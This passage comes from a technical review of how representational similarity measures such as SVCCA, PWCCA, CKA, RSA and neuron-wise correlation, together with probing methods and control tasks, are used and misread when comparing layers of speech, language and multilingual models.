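| BERT, trained, best layer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Trained networks scored higher than untrained ones throughout, and BERT's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22. But much of the regression score did not come from training. With λ = 1, even word counts scored 0.40, and training raised the score of BERT's best layer only from 0.52 to 0.60. Under RSA with the same setting, only the trained networks scored clearly above zero.

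The baseline of such a comparison can even be negative, as a test on an artificial language shows. Chrupała and Alishahi trained LSTMs on arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), whose structure is fully known. With λ = 0.5, an untrained LSTM had an RSA score of −0.33 against the expressions' trees. An LSTM trained to rewrite the expressions with the operator first, a task that depends on their structure, scored 0.53. The difference of 0.86 describes the effect of training better than the score of 0.53 alone.

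Chrupała and Alishahi explain the negative score by noting that distances between trees tend to be large, while distances in the untrained network tend to be small. That can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation doesn't depend on the average of either set of distances. They also warn against computing the same difference for the regression, since an untrained and a trained network may predict the trees from quite different information.

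### Comparing speech models with labels

CCA can also use labels directly. Each label becomes a matrix column with 1 in the rows that have that label and 0 elsewhere. CCA then finds the weighted sums of neurons that best separate the labels. This is very close to a linear probe, as is comparing an image classifier's layers with a single class score.

Researchers have used this kind of comparison mainly on speech models that learn from recordings without transcripts. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) studied wav2vec 2.0, a Transformer that learns to identify hidden stretches of audio. They averaged its activations over each word and used PWCCA to compare the results with two sets of word vectors, one trained to reflect pronunciation and the other, GloVe, computed from written text to reflect meaning. For word and phone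 labels (phones are individual speech sounds), they clustered the activations and measured the mutual information between clusters and labels instead of using CCA.

Information about sound was strongest in the lowest layers, followed in higher layers by information about phones, then word identity, then word meaning. Similarity to GloVe peaked in layers 7 and 8 of the 12-layer model and layers 14 to 16 of a 24-layer model. Higher layers became more like the input again, as if the model were reconstructing it.

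In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) then applied PWCCA directly to phone and word labels in eleven models. They used about 7,000 speech segments, covering 39 phones or 500 words. They fitted the weighted sums on 80% of the segments, tuned the method on 10% and measured the correlations on the remaining 10%. Without held-out data, even unrelated labels would have an expected mean squared canonical correlation of 0.14 with a layer of 768 neurons on 5,600 segments. The 2021 study held out no data, but the trends across layers were similar either way. In an untrained model, the representations changed little from layer to layer, so the trends came from training.

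The label scores also predicted which layers were useful. Pasad and colleagues trained separate networks to perform tasks such as speech recognition, each using a single layer from one of two models. The rank correlation between a layer's word score and its performance averaged 0.90 over ten combinations of model and task. When the task network could use all layers and learned a weight for each, the correlation between these weights and the layers' performance was only 0.66. However, training for speech recognition failed on two of the upper layers of the large wav2vec model, despite their decent phone score of 0.6.

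*What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023) extended the comparison to part of speech. Its reference gives each word 45 numbers, the shares of its occurrences in an annotated text collection that have each of 45 tags. Every occurrence of "run" therefore gets the same mix of noun and verb, whatever its role in the sentence. Because the numbers depend only on the word, each is a weighted sum of the columns that mark word identity. If the identity of every word can be read perfectly from a layer, that layer will have canonical correlations of 1 with this reference, even if it does not group nouns with nouns or verbs with verbs. Testing whether the model's representations reflect a word's role in its context would require a tagger that reads whole sentences, or labels for individual occurrences.

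## Comparing training objectives and languages

Researchers can also compare representations without linguistic labels by choosing models or inputs that differ in one known respect. If two models differ only in their training objective, any difference between their representations beyond what random seeds usually produce comes from that objective. If one model is given the same sentences in two languages, the difference between its representations comes from the languages.

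### Three objectives on the same text

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer Transformers on three tasks, using the same architecture, initial weights and English sentences. The translation model learned to translate the sentences into German, and the comparison used only its encoder. The language model learned to predict each word from the words before it. The masked language model, like BERT, learned to restore hidden or replaced words from the context on both sides.

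They compared the models layer by layer with PWCCA. With more than 100,000 tokens and only 512 neurons per layer, the chance level was negligible. Models with different objectives were much further apart than models that differed only in their seed. The translation model and the masked model were closer to each other than either was to the language model. Both receive the whole sentence and must represent the current word, whereas the language model receives only the preceding words and must represent the next one.

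PWCCA shows that the objective matters, but not which information the layers gain or lose. To find out, Voita and colleagues took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped their representations at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and measured the mutual information between the clusters and the input token. Information about the input token fell steadily from layer to layer in the language model and fell less in the translation model. In the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. This recovery is possible because a single token's representation can regain lost information from its neighbours' representations, which may still contain it, although a whole layer can't regain information about the input that an earlier layer has lost.

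A second method gave a similar picture. For 1,000 occurrences each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues checked whether the occurrences with the most similar representations also shared some property:

- In the language model, the identity of the previous word mattered less in higher layers, while the identity of the next word mattered more.
- In the masked model, the neighbouring words mattered most at the second layer and less after that.
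- In the translation model, a word's position in the sentence was still noticeable in the last layer. The other two models lost more of it.

They also tested supertags, detailed grammatical labels that specify what a word combines with on its left and right. An automatic tagger assigned these labels. Across its layers, the language model first accumulated information about the left half of the supertag, then lost it as information about the right half emerged. This explains why a probe for syntax can do best in the middle layers of a language model, since the upper layers replace information about the past with information about the prediction.

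PWCCA can also measure the effect of an intervention. Voita and colleagues prevented the other tokens in a sentence from attending to one chosen token at one layer, and measured how much the representations of those other tokens changed. Rare words generally had more influence than frequent ones, with extreme effects in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the language model. The extreme effects disappeared in models trained with 10% of the input words replaced at random, so they were probably due to overfitting.

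Voita and colleagues suggest that masked training may prepare a model better for other tasks, because a left-to-right model discards information about the current word and the words before it, and has no access to the words that follow. They did not train the models on other tasks to test this.

### Pretrained models and fine-tuning

Researchers who use publicly released models lose this control over data and design but can compare many more systems. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet on the Penn Treebank. ELMo is mostly recurrent, and the others are Transformers. XLNet learns to predict the words of a sentence in varying orders.

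One measure matched each neuron in a layer with the most strongly correlated neuron in another layer and averaged these correlations. The average was high between layers of the same model and low between layers of different models. Linear CKA, which compares whole layers, was fairly high between models too. The highest scores between models came from a mixed measure, which predicts each neuron of one layer from all the neurons of the other. The models therefore contain much of the same information but distribute it differently over neurons, as Li and colleagues found for image networks. Neuron-level similarity within a model is high partly because each Transformer layer adds its output to its input, so neuron 7 in one layer carries over into neuron 7 in the next.

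Models from the same family were the most similar to each other. A Transformer version of ELMo was more similar to the recurrent ELMo models and GPT than to BERT or XLNet, which suggests that the training objective affects the representation considerably. But models from the same family usually also share training data. Even untrained models were more similar within a family than across families, so part of the similarity comes from the design alone.

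Wu and colleagues also concluded that information is more localised in individual neurons in higher layers, because the neuron-level score minus the SVCCA score mostly increases with depth. This difference could increase just because the SVCCA score falls, and their whole-layer measures did show less similarity between models in higher layers. The result is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion.

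The results are firmer for fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a specific task. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four classification tasks and found that the upper layers changed most. If the lower layers hardly need to change, it should be possible to freeze them. The table shows how freezing six layers throughout fine-tuning affected performance.

| Model | Frozen layers | Film reviews | Inference between sentences | Question and answer | Duplicate questions |
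|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 92.4 | 84.1 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| BERT | Lowest six | 93.0 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| BERT | Highest six | 92.0 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| XLNet | None | 93.9 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| XLNet | Lowest six | 93.9 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| XLNet | Highest six | 93.1 | 84.8 | 87.9 | 90.8 |

This experiment includes a run with the upper layers frozen, a control that Raghu and colleagues' freeze training lacked. Freezing the lower layers was better in seven of the eight comparisons (the exception is XLNet on duplicate questions), although several of the differences are under one point.

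Fine-tuning can change the middle layers more than the upper ones. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), SVCCA similarity between language models fine-tuned for translation and their base model was lowest in the middle layers, with a mean of 0.91 at layer 12. Models fine-tuned on more languages differed more from the base model. The upper layers may need less adjustment for translation than for classification, because a model that learns to translate still produces text, while one that learns to classify needs a new kind of output.

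### Translated sentences as rows

To compare languages, researchers run one model on a set of sentences and on their translations, and build a matrix for each language. Each row is usually the average of a sentence's token vectors. Matching rows represent translations of each other, so row 50 might be a sentence in the English matrix and its translation in the French one. The SVCCA score measures how similarly the model arranges the sentences in the two languages.

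A sentence and its translation can have very different vectors even when the similarity score is high. For example, a model with 768 neurons might use the first 384 for English sentences and the other 384 for French ones, with the same pattern of activity in each half. CCA, SVCCA and CKA would all be 1, because the two matrices differ only in the order of their neurons. Yet a classifier trained on the English sentences would be useless for French, since it would have learned nothing about the French half. The score is also 1 if every French vector equals the English one plus the same constant vector, because centring subtracts the column means and so removes the constant.

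In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) applied SVCCA to a model that translates between English and 102 other languages, trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs. For the comparison, they used about 3,000 sentences, each available in every language.

The languages clustered by family, and within families by branch. Among the Turkic languages, for instance, Turkish and Azeri formed one group and Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Kazakh another. Writing systems also had an effect, which was strongest in the embedding layer and weaker higher up in the encoder. Yet even in the embedding layer, Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian in Roman letters, so the model evidently grouped them by how their words are used rather than how they are spelled.

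When the model translated into English, its encoder's representations of the source languages became more similar from layer to layer. When it translated from English, the representations of the English sentences diverged according to the target language, indicated by a marker at the start of the input. The encoder thus begins adapting the representations to the target language.

*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) reports scores of around 0.5 to 0.6 between source languages. They are hard to interpret without a chance level. The standard width for this type of Transformer is 1,024 neurons. On 3,000 sentences, two unrelated layers would score about 0.5 if truncation kept all 1,024 directions, and about 0.27 if it kept 300. The family clusters are more reliable than the absolute scores, because chance should raise the scores of related and unrelated languages by similar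 amounts. The increase in scores through the encoder is less certain, since the number of directions that truncation keeps can change from layer to layer.

Averaging over tokens also affected a result for translation from English. When Kudugunta and colleagues instead used one row per token, the representations still diverged in the lower encoder layers, but no longer at the top. They suggest that the difference may be an artefact of the token-level method. However, both matrices come from the same English tokens in the same order, so their rows correspond exactly, and it is not obvious that averaging gives the better answer.

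They then fine-tuned the model on one language at a time and compared each language's encoder representations before and after. Translation quality dropped more for languages whose representations changed more. Representations changed little for languages with plenty of training data and for languages related to the one used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Nyanja, a language with little data, was an exception and degraded all languages about equally.

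### Does multilingual BERT separate languages or align them?

The translation model learned from pairs of translated sentences. Multilingual BERT learned from Wikipedia articles in about 100 languages, by filling in missing words and judging whether one sentence came right after another. Neither task indicated which sentences in different languages have the same meaning. In *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested whether the model still has a common representation for all languages, which they call an interlingua. They took one vector for each of 15,000 translated inputs, from a marker that BERT places at the start of every text. PWCCA similarity between languages fell with depth until the last layer. The scores from layer 6 upwards also yielded a tree much like linguists' family tree of languages. They concluded that BERT progressively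 separates languages instead of merging them.

Using CKA, Muller and colleagues (2021) and Conneau and colleagues (2020) found nearly the opposite. Representations of different languages became more alike up to the middle layers and moderately less alike after that. Muller and colleagues called this pattern "first align, then predict", because the model has to return to a particular language to predict its words. They also had evidence from the model's behaviour.

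The two sides differed in their measure and in how they represented a sentence. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, tested every combination on the same 10,000 sentence pairs per language:

| Sentence vector | PWCCA | SVCCA with 20 directions | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Languages diverge with depth | Languages converge | Languages converge |
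| Average of all tokens | Languages converge, less clearly | Languages converge | Languages converge |

Only Singh and colleagues' combination produced divergence, and changing either the measure or the sentence vector removed it.

Sample size does not explain the conflict, because Del and Fishel reproduced both patterns with the same number of sentences. With 768 neurons and 15,000 inputs, the expected mean squared correlation of unrelated layers is only 0.05. This value is the same for every layer because all layers have the same width, so chance alone would not produce a steady fall. Del and Fishel did not vary the number of sentences, so their study does not show how much sample size affects the height of the curves.

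The start marker was a poor choice for the lower layers because it begins as the same vector in every sentence and gains information about the sentence only gradually. In the first five layers, the markers of two unrelated sentences had a cosine similarity close to 1, as did those of a sentence and its translation. When Del and Fishel used the start marker to search the 10,000 candidates for each English sentence's translation, the closest vector was almost never the right one in the lowest layers. The high PWCCA scores there must therefore come from faint variation that carries little information about the sentence's meaning. PWCCA's whitening step lets it detect such variation.

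PWCCA and SVCCA may differ on the same markers because SVCCA kept only the 20 strongest directions, while PWCCA used all 768. The strongest directions may converge across languages while many weaker ones diverge, in which case both curves are correct but describe different parts of the layer.

The family tree is also compatible with a shared representation. A tree depends only on which languages are more alike than others, so it can look the same whether all the scores are high or low. Del and Fishel compared all 378 pairs of 28 languages using CKA on averaged token representations. Most languages were similar to each other in the middle layers, yet they still clustered by family, with Estonian next to Finnish and Latvian next to Lithuanian. Urdu, Hindi, Swahili and Thai were outliers.

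### When CKA misses shared structure

Del and Fishel had recommended CKA or SVCCA with averaged tokens, but a year later, in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022), they found a case where CKA failed. They trained three versions of XLM-R, another multilingual model, that differed only in where they normalise activations. They then fine-tuned each version on an English inference task and tested it on French and Bulgarian. All three were 70–72% accurate in those languages and 79–81% accurate in English. In one version, however, CKA between English and the other languages was near zero from layer 6 upwards, and a second seed gave the same result.

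SVCCA and PWCCA were about 0.5 to 0.8 in these layers, and choosing the closest vector still found more than half of the French translations. CKA's weighting probably explains the difference. If one direction holds nearly all the variance in each language, CKA is close to the squared correlation between those two directions, regardless of what the hundreds of other directions share.

Del and Fishel proposed average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) instead. Since both languages run through the same network, neuron 7 for English corresponds to neuron 7 for French. ANC correlates the two columns for each neuron and averages the absolute values:

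ANC = (1/p) Σᵢ |corr(xᵢ, yᵢ)|

ANC is sensitive to the choice of axes. SVCCA was designed to avoid this, but the sensitivity is useful here because a classifier trained on English attaches a weight to each neuron, so it can work for French only if the same neurons respond in the same way. In the example with separate English and French halves, ANC would be low. Its chance level, the value for unrelated neurons, is about 0.8/√n for n sentences, whatever the layer's width. For 10,000 sentences, that is 0.008.

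Taking the absolute value of the correlation suits this purpose less well. A neuron that responds in opposite ways to English and French counts as a perfect match, but it would push a classifier trained on English toward wrong answers on French. Del and Fishel take absolute values because the next layer can reverse a sign, but that layer can't reverse it for French alone unless its input also indicates the language.

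Measured with average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), similarity between languages rose and then fell across the layers of all the XLM-R and XGLM models tested, the largest of which had 10.7 billion parameters. This "first align, then predict" pattern is not specific to masked language models, since XGLM predicts the next word from left to right.

### Multilingual models in 2025 and 2026

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested whether such scores predict performance across languages. They used 21 left-to-right models with up to 14 billion parameters from five families, including Qwen3. They fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks, tested it on up to nine other languages, and compared the results with four measures of how much the original models share between languages.

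Two of the measures, CKA and ANC, were computed on 1,012 sentences in ten languages. A third, interlingual local overlap (ILO), needs no translated pairs. It scores how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages, and how many other languages they include. The fourth, GMM dominance, keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variance, then measures how often a token looks more typical of a foreign language than of its own.

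| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | After controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | Significant within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | No |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | No |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | No |

CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73, even though one model family, OPT, was trained almost entirely on English text. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to anisotropy, in which a model's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so any two look similar. Centring removes any constant shift in the vectors, so the shift can't raise CKA, but a few dominant directions can still distort it. The small sample may also have compressed the range. If the variance were evenly spread, CKA without debiasing on 1,012 sentences would be 0.50 between unrelated layers of 1,024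 neurons and 0.83 between unrelated layers of 5,120 neurons.

The probing results also matter for SVCCA, although the study did not test it. In the layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models where GMM dominance was highest, two directions held 98% of the variance. A probe could not identify a token's language from these two directions, but it was right 96–99% of the time when given all the others. SVCCA usually keeps only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, so it could drop most of those others, and with them nearly all the information that distinguishes the languages.

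The same result is evidence against a strict choice between an interlingua and separate languages, because a model can represent translations similarly and still encode the language of each token. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the best transfer of all the families, yet a token's language could be read almost perfectly from their layers.

ILO's lead is based on only five families, and Holmström and colleagues do not claim that sharing causes transfer. More varied training data could produce both sharing and transfer.

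SVCCA did much better in *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), which used it as a baseline for a new measure and found correlations of about 0.85 to 0.94 between SVCCA scores and results on multilingual benchmarks. That paper probably compares languages within a model, while Holmström and colleagues compare whole models. A high correlation is easier to get within a model, because a language with little training data tends to have both poor alignment and poor results.

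Comparisons of recent models still need simple controls. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared models trained with different amounts of translated text. All of them had the most overlap between languages in the middle layers, even those that had seen no translations. But the cosine similarity between Finnish sentences and random English sentences followed the same curve across the layers as the similarity between Finnish sentences and their correct translations, so only the gap between correct and random pairs is evidence of shared meaning. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) applies this control by computing CKA for both matched and shuffled sentences, using models that each learned a single language and share no vocabulary, parameters or training text.

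Earlier work suggests that separately trained models can represent different languages in quite similar ways. In *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022), CKA on translated sentences was only slightly lower between separately trained monolingual models than within bilingual ones, and it was highest in the first few layers. It also correlated at over 0.9 with how well sentences could be matched to their translations. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared one large language model's activations on English book passages with another's on their German translations. The passages' nearest neighbours overlapped less than when both models were given the same language, and the overlap was greatest between the middle layers.

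## What a similarity score can show about linguistic content

If a language model's layer resembles a layer of a part-of-speech tagger, this suggests that the language model represents part of speech. The inference assumes that the tagger's layer encodes part of speech and that the two layers are more similar than a baseline would explain. When researchers track the score during training, they also assume that a rising score means the model is learning part of speech.

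Saphra and Lopez, in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, justify their method by claiming that if a language model encodes a category, it must resemble a model trained to predict that category. Even if this were true, it would only support concluding from low similarity that the language model does not encode the category. Concluding from high similarity that it does requires the converse, and simple examples show that both the claim and its converse can fail.

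We can check the first premise by looking at the tagger's accuracy. Saphra and Lopez's coarse part-of-speech tagger was right 93% of the time for the current word and 50% for the next word, compared with 21% after training on shuffled labels. The next word often can't be determined from the words before it, so the 50% is not a defect, but that tagger's layer holds a prediction of the tag rather than the tag itself. The topic tagger picked the right article out of 100 only 36% of the time, so the premise is only partly true for topic. An accurate tagger also represents much more about its input than the property it predicts, and any of that extra information can make it similar to a language model.

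### Four hard cases

Suppose that truncation leaves 100 directions in a tagger's layer and 100 in a language model's, and that 99 are common to both. The tagger's remaining direction encodes grammatical number, and the language model's is unrelated to anything in the tagger. The canonical correlations are 99 ones and a zero, so the SVCCA score is 0.99, and CKA is the same if all directions have equal variance. Yet a linear probe for number on the language model would do no better than guessing. The shuffled baseline reveals the problem only if the shuffled tagger has the same 99 directions and also scores 0.99. If it shares only 90 with the language model, the real tagger scores well above the baseline, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the language model encodes number.

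A score extremely close to 1 does rule this out. Let p be the number of directions in the tagger's layer, let the language model have at least as many, and let m be the mean canonical correlation. No correlation exceeds 1, so

smallest canonical correlation ≥ 1 − p(1 − m)

If the SVCCA score is high enough, every weighted sum of the tagger's directions, including the one it uses to predict number, must correlate strongly with some weighted sum of the language model's. With 100 directions, a score of 0.999 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9, but a score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee any correlation. Saphra and Lopez's two language models with different seeds scored only about 0.64, which guarantees nothing for a tagger with three or more directions.

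In the second case, the two layers share only grammatical number, so one correlation is 1, the other 99 are 0, and the score is 0.01. On 10,000 independent inputs, chance would raise the score to about 0.094, compared with 0.085 for layers that share nothing. The language model encodes number perfectly well, but the score is low because the rest of its layer does not resemble the tagger's. The full list of correlations would reveal a shared direction, because chance would hardly ever produce a correlation above 0.2. Identifying that direction as number requires comparing it with labels, as a probe does.

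Both cases arise because CCA and CKA average over all possible readout targets. Harvey and colleagues suggest exploring other distributions of targets. If grammatical number is the only target, the readouts from the two layers don't agree at all in the first case and agree perfectly in the second. Both results are correct, but this approach requires labels for grammatical number and amounts to comparing two probes.

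In the third case, one layer determines the other completely and the score is still zero. Let layer X have one neuron for whether the subject is plural and one for whether the verb is plural. Layer Y has a single neuron, their product, which is 1 if subject and verb agree. The test sentences contain all four combinations equally often:

| Subject plural (X) | Verb plural (X) | Agreement (Y) |
|---|---|---|
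| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

If we multiply the last column by either of the others, the products add up to zero. All correlations are therefore zero, and so are CCA and linear CKA. A linear probe for agreement also fails on X, but a probe with a hidden layer can succeed. CKA with a Gaussian kernel detects the connection too. Kornblith and colleagues note that for universal kernels, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. This CKA is 0.17 when the kernel width is 2, which is the distance between two inputs in X that differ in one neuron, and 0.47 when the width is 1.

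Whether X encodes agreement depends on the definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, whatever its geometric form. In the example, X contains all the information in Y plus one more bit, so the two are not equivalent.

In the fourth case, the score is high without any grammatical information. Suppose two networks both have ten neurons, each responding to one of ten bands of word frequency, and an eleventh neuron that is unrelated to the other network. After centring, the ten frequency neurons span nine directions, so the networks share nine of their ten directions, and SVCCA gives 0.9 if truncation keeps them all. CKA can be high even if the networks share only one direction. If word frequency is a single direction that holds half of each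 layer's variance, and 50 unrelated directions hold 1% each, CKA is 0.98.

Similarity to a part-of-speech tagger can reflect word frequency as well as grammar, because the most common words are mostly articles, prepositions and pronouns, so frequency helps predict the tag. Neither frequency nor grammar helps predict shuffled labels, so a score above the shuffled baseline could come from either. A tagger trained to predict frequency bands would be a more informative comparison.

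A rising score has the same problems and can also mislead about when the model began to represent a feature. Suppose the language model represents grammatical number from the start of training, in a direction that holds 0.5% of the variance at first and 2% later. Truncation may drop this direction early on and keep it later. The model's similarity to a number tagger would then rise, even though a probe could have decoded number all along.

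### Saphra and Lopez's structural view

Saphra and Lopez have good reasons for preferring similarity to probes. Researchers mean different things when they say that a layer "encodes" a property. On an informational view, a layer encodes a property if it contains the information in any form. Saphra and Lopez consider this too generous, and cite translation models in which a classifier could often predict the right tense from the activations even when the translation used the wrong one. On a strict structural view, the property has to be a linear function of the activations, which is too narrow for a middle layer whose output the network will transform further. Their method falls between these views, because it compares a layer used to predict words with a layer used to predict tags and does not require the tag to be directly readable from either.

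This can help with the third case. If an agreement tagger also keeps subject number and verb number separate until a later layer, its early layer resembles X, even though no linear probe can read agreement from either.

A second advantage of SVCCA is that it fits no function from activations to labels, so it has no probe that could memorise the tags. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can learn the tags word by word. With enough training examples, probes on random word vectors often do better than probes on the middle layers of a trained model. However, the tagger did learn from labels, and it may have memorised them word by word. It will then resemble any language model that represents word identity, even one that does not represent part of speech.

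Third, the method compares layers of the same type, embedding with embedding and recurrent with recurrent. A simple probe can miss information that only a recurrent layer could use. In support of this approach, Saphra and Lopez found that different layers of their language model were less similar to each other than to the corresponding layers of a model with another seed. This may not hold for Transformers, since Ding and colleagues found the opposite for layer 7 of BERT under PWCCA.

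### Control tasks and description length

To address memorisation in probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how easily a probe can memorise. For part of speech, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, in roughly the same proportions as the real tags, so every occurrence of "walk" has the same meaningless tag. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

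The table gives their results in per cent for the first recurrent layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict part of speech equally well, but the largest could have done so mostly by memorising. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help. A second task was to find the word each word depends on grammatically, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons did slightly better on its control task than on the task itself.

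Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on part of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. If control accuracy came from the probe alone, the probe should learn the control task from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support the objection, because the same kind of linear probe reached 71.2% on the control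 task with one layer of ELMo and 65.2% with the other. Selectivity thus depends partly on how easily a probe can recover a word's identity from the layer.

Control tasks remain in use, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Researchers can also adapt them to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control.

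The same idea would give SVCCA a stricter baseline than shuffled labels. One could train a tagger on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which it can learn only by representing word identity. If a tagger trained on real part-of-speech tags resembled the language model more than this one did, words and their frequencies would be a less likely explanation for the resemblance.

Description-length probing deals with memorisation through the codelength, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also used to track BERT's training. If a probe gives probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ) to the correct label yᵢ of word i with activations xᵢ, then sending all the labels takes

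L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. The receiver also needs the probe. As *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains, a variational code transmits the probe explicitly, whereas an online code avoids this by sending the labels in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels so far and use it for the next block.

For example, take 1,000 nouns, half of them singular and half plural. Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the probe guesses and 0.15 bits if it gives the right label a probability of 0.9. If the probe guesses for the first 100 labels and then reaches this level, the total code length is about 237 bits. If it needs 500 labels on another layer, the total is 576 bits, even though its final accuracy is the same. Memorising labels word by word takes many examples, so it makes the code longer. Hewitt and Liang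 relied on the same effect when they found that training part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences made them more selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which proposed the method, reports that its results are more stable and informative than those of standard probes.

### Simple and early features dominate

A property can barely affect a similarity score even when a network represents it and relies on it fully. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the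 variance and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

Because CKA weights directions by variance, the easy feature would count about a hundred times as much as the hard one in a comparison of two such networks. SVCCA would be less biased if it kept enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, but not if it kept only a small fixed number. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced a network's layer to its top two principal directions, the network's output was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with at least four directions.

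RSA gave misleading results about what the networks had learned. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some comparisons, two networks that computed hard features of the same kind were less similar to each other under RSA than to networks that computed only easy features.

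Lampinen and colleagues trace the bias to two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more variance. There are also more ways to represent a hard feature than an easy one. To test whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can compute "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The intermediate steps in these two methods are not linear transformations of each other. When the networks learned the hard feature first and the analysis allowed for all ways of representing it, the gap disappeared.

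In the training curves, the variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while it was rapidly improving on the hard feature. A model's similarity score with a tagger for an easy property could therefore rise because the model is learning something else.

In a more language-like test, transformers were trained to identify several properties of English sentences generated from a grammar, such as sentence structure, tense and the main subject. Grammatical number was one of the features they represented weakly. Just before the output, the identity of the nouns explained far more of the variance in the representations than whether they were singular or plural, probably because there were many possible nouns but only two values for number. These models learned to classify sentences, so the result may not hold for language models. The bias toward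 easily learned features also isn't universal, since some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

Neuroscientists often treat the similarity between two individuals as the most that a model could achieve, much as Saphra and Lopez treat the similarity between two seeds. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that two networks may carry out an important part of the task in ways that don't match linearly. Using their similarity as the reference value then means treating this part as noise. Lampinen and colleagues also doubt that a better measure alone will solve the problem. A measure that ignored variance would give weight to directions that do nothing, and in the network with two outputs, at most two directions of the last hidden layer can affect its behaviour.

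### Same function, different representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived how much the hidden representation can vary among linear networks with one hidden layer that compute the same function. The output weights can undo any invertible linear transformation of the hidden layer, and such transformations don't change CCA similarity. But the hidden layer can also carry features that the task doesn't need, which changes its subspace and therefore affects CCA similarity.

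Suppose the inputs have three independent features and the task is to output the first. One network's hidden layer holds features 1 and 2, another's holds features 1 and 3, and both networks give the extra feature an output weight of zero. The networks compute the same function, but their mean canonical correlation is 0.5. If each had nine extra independent features that the other lacked, the mean would be 0.1. Two networks could also both hold features 1 and 2, but one could output feature 1 and the other feature 2. Their similarity would be 1, although their outputs would be unrelated.

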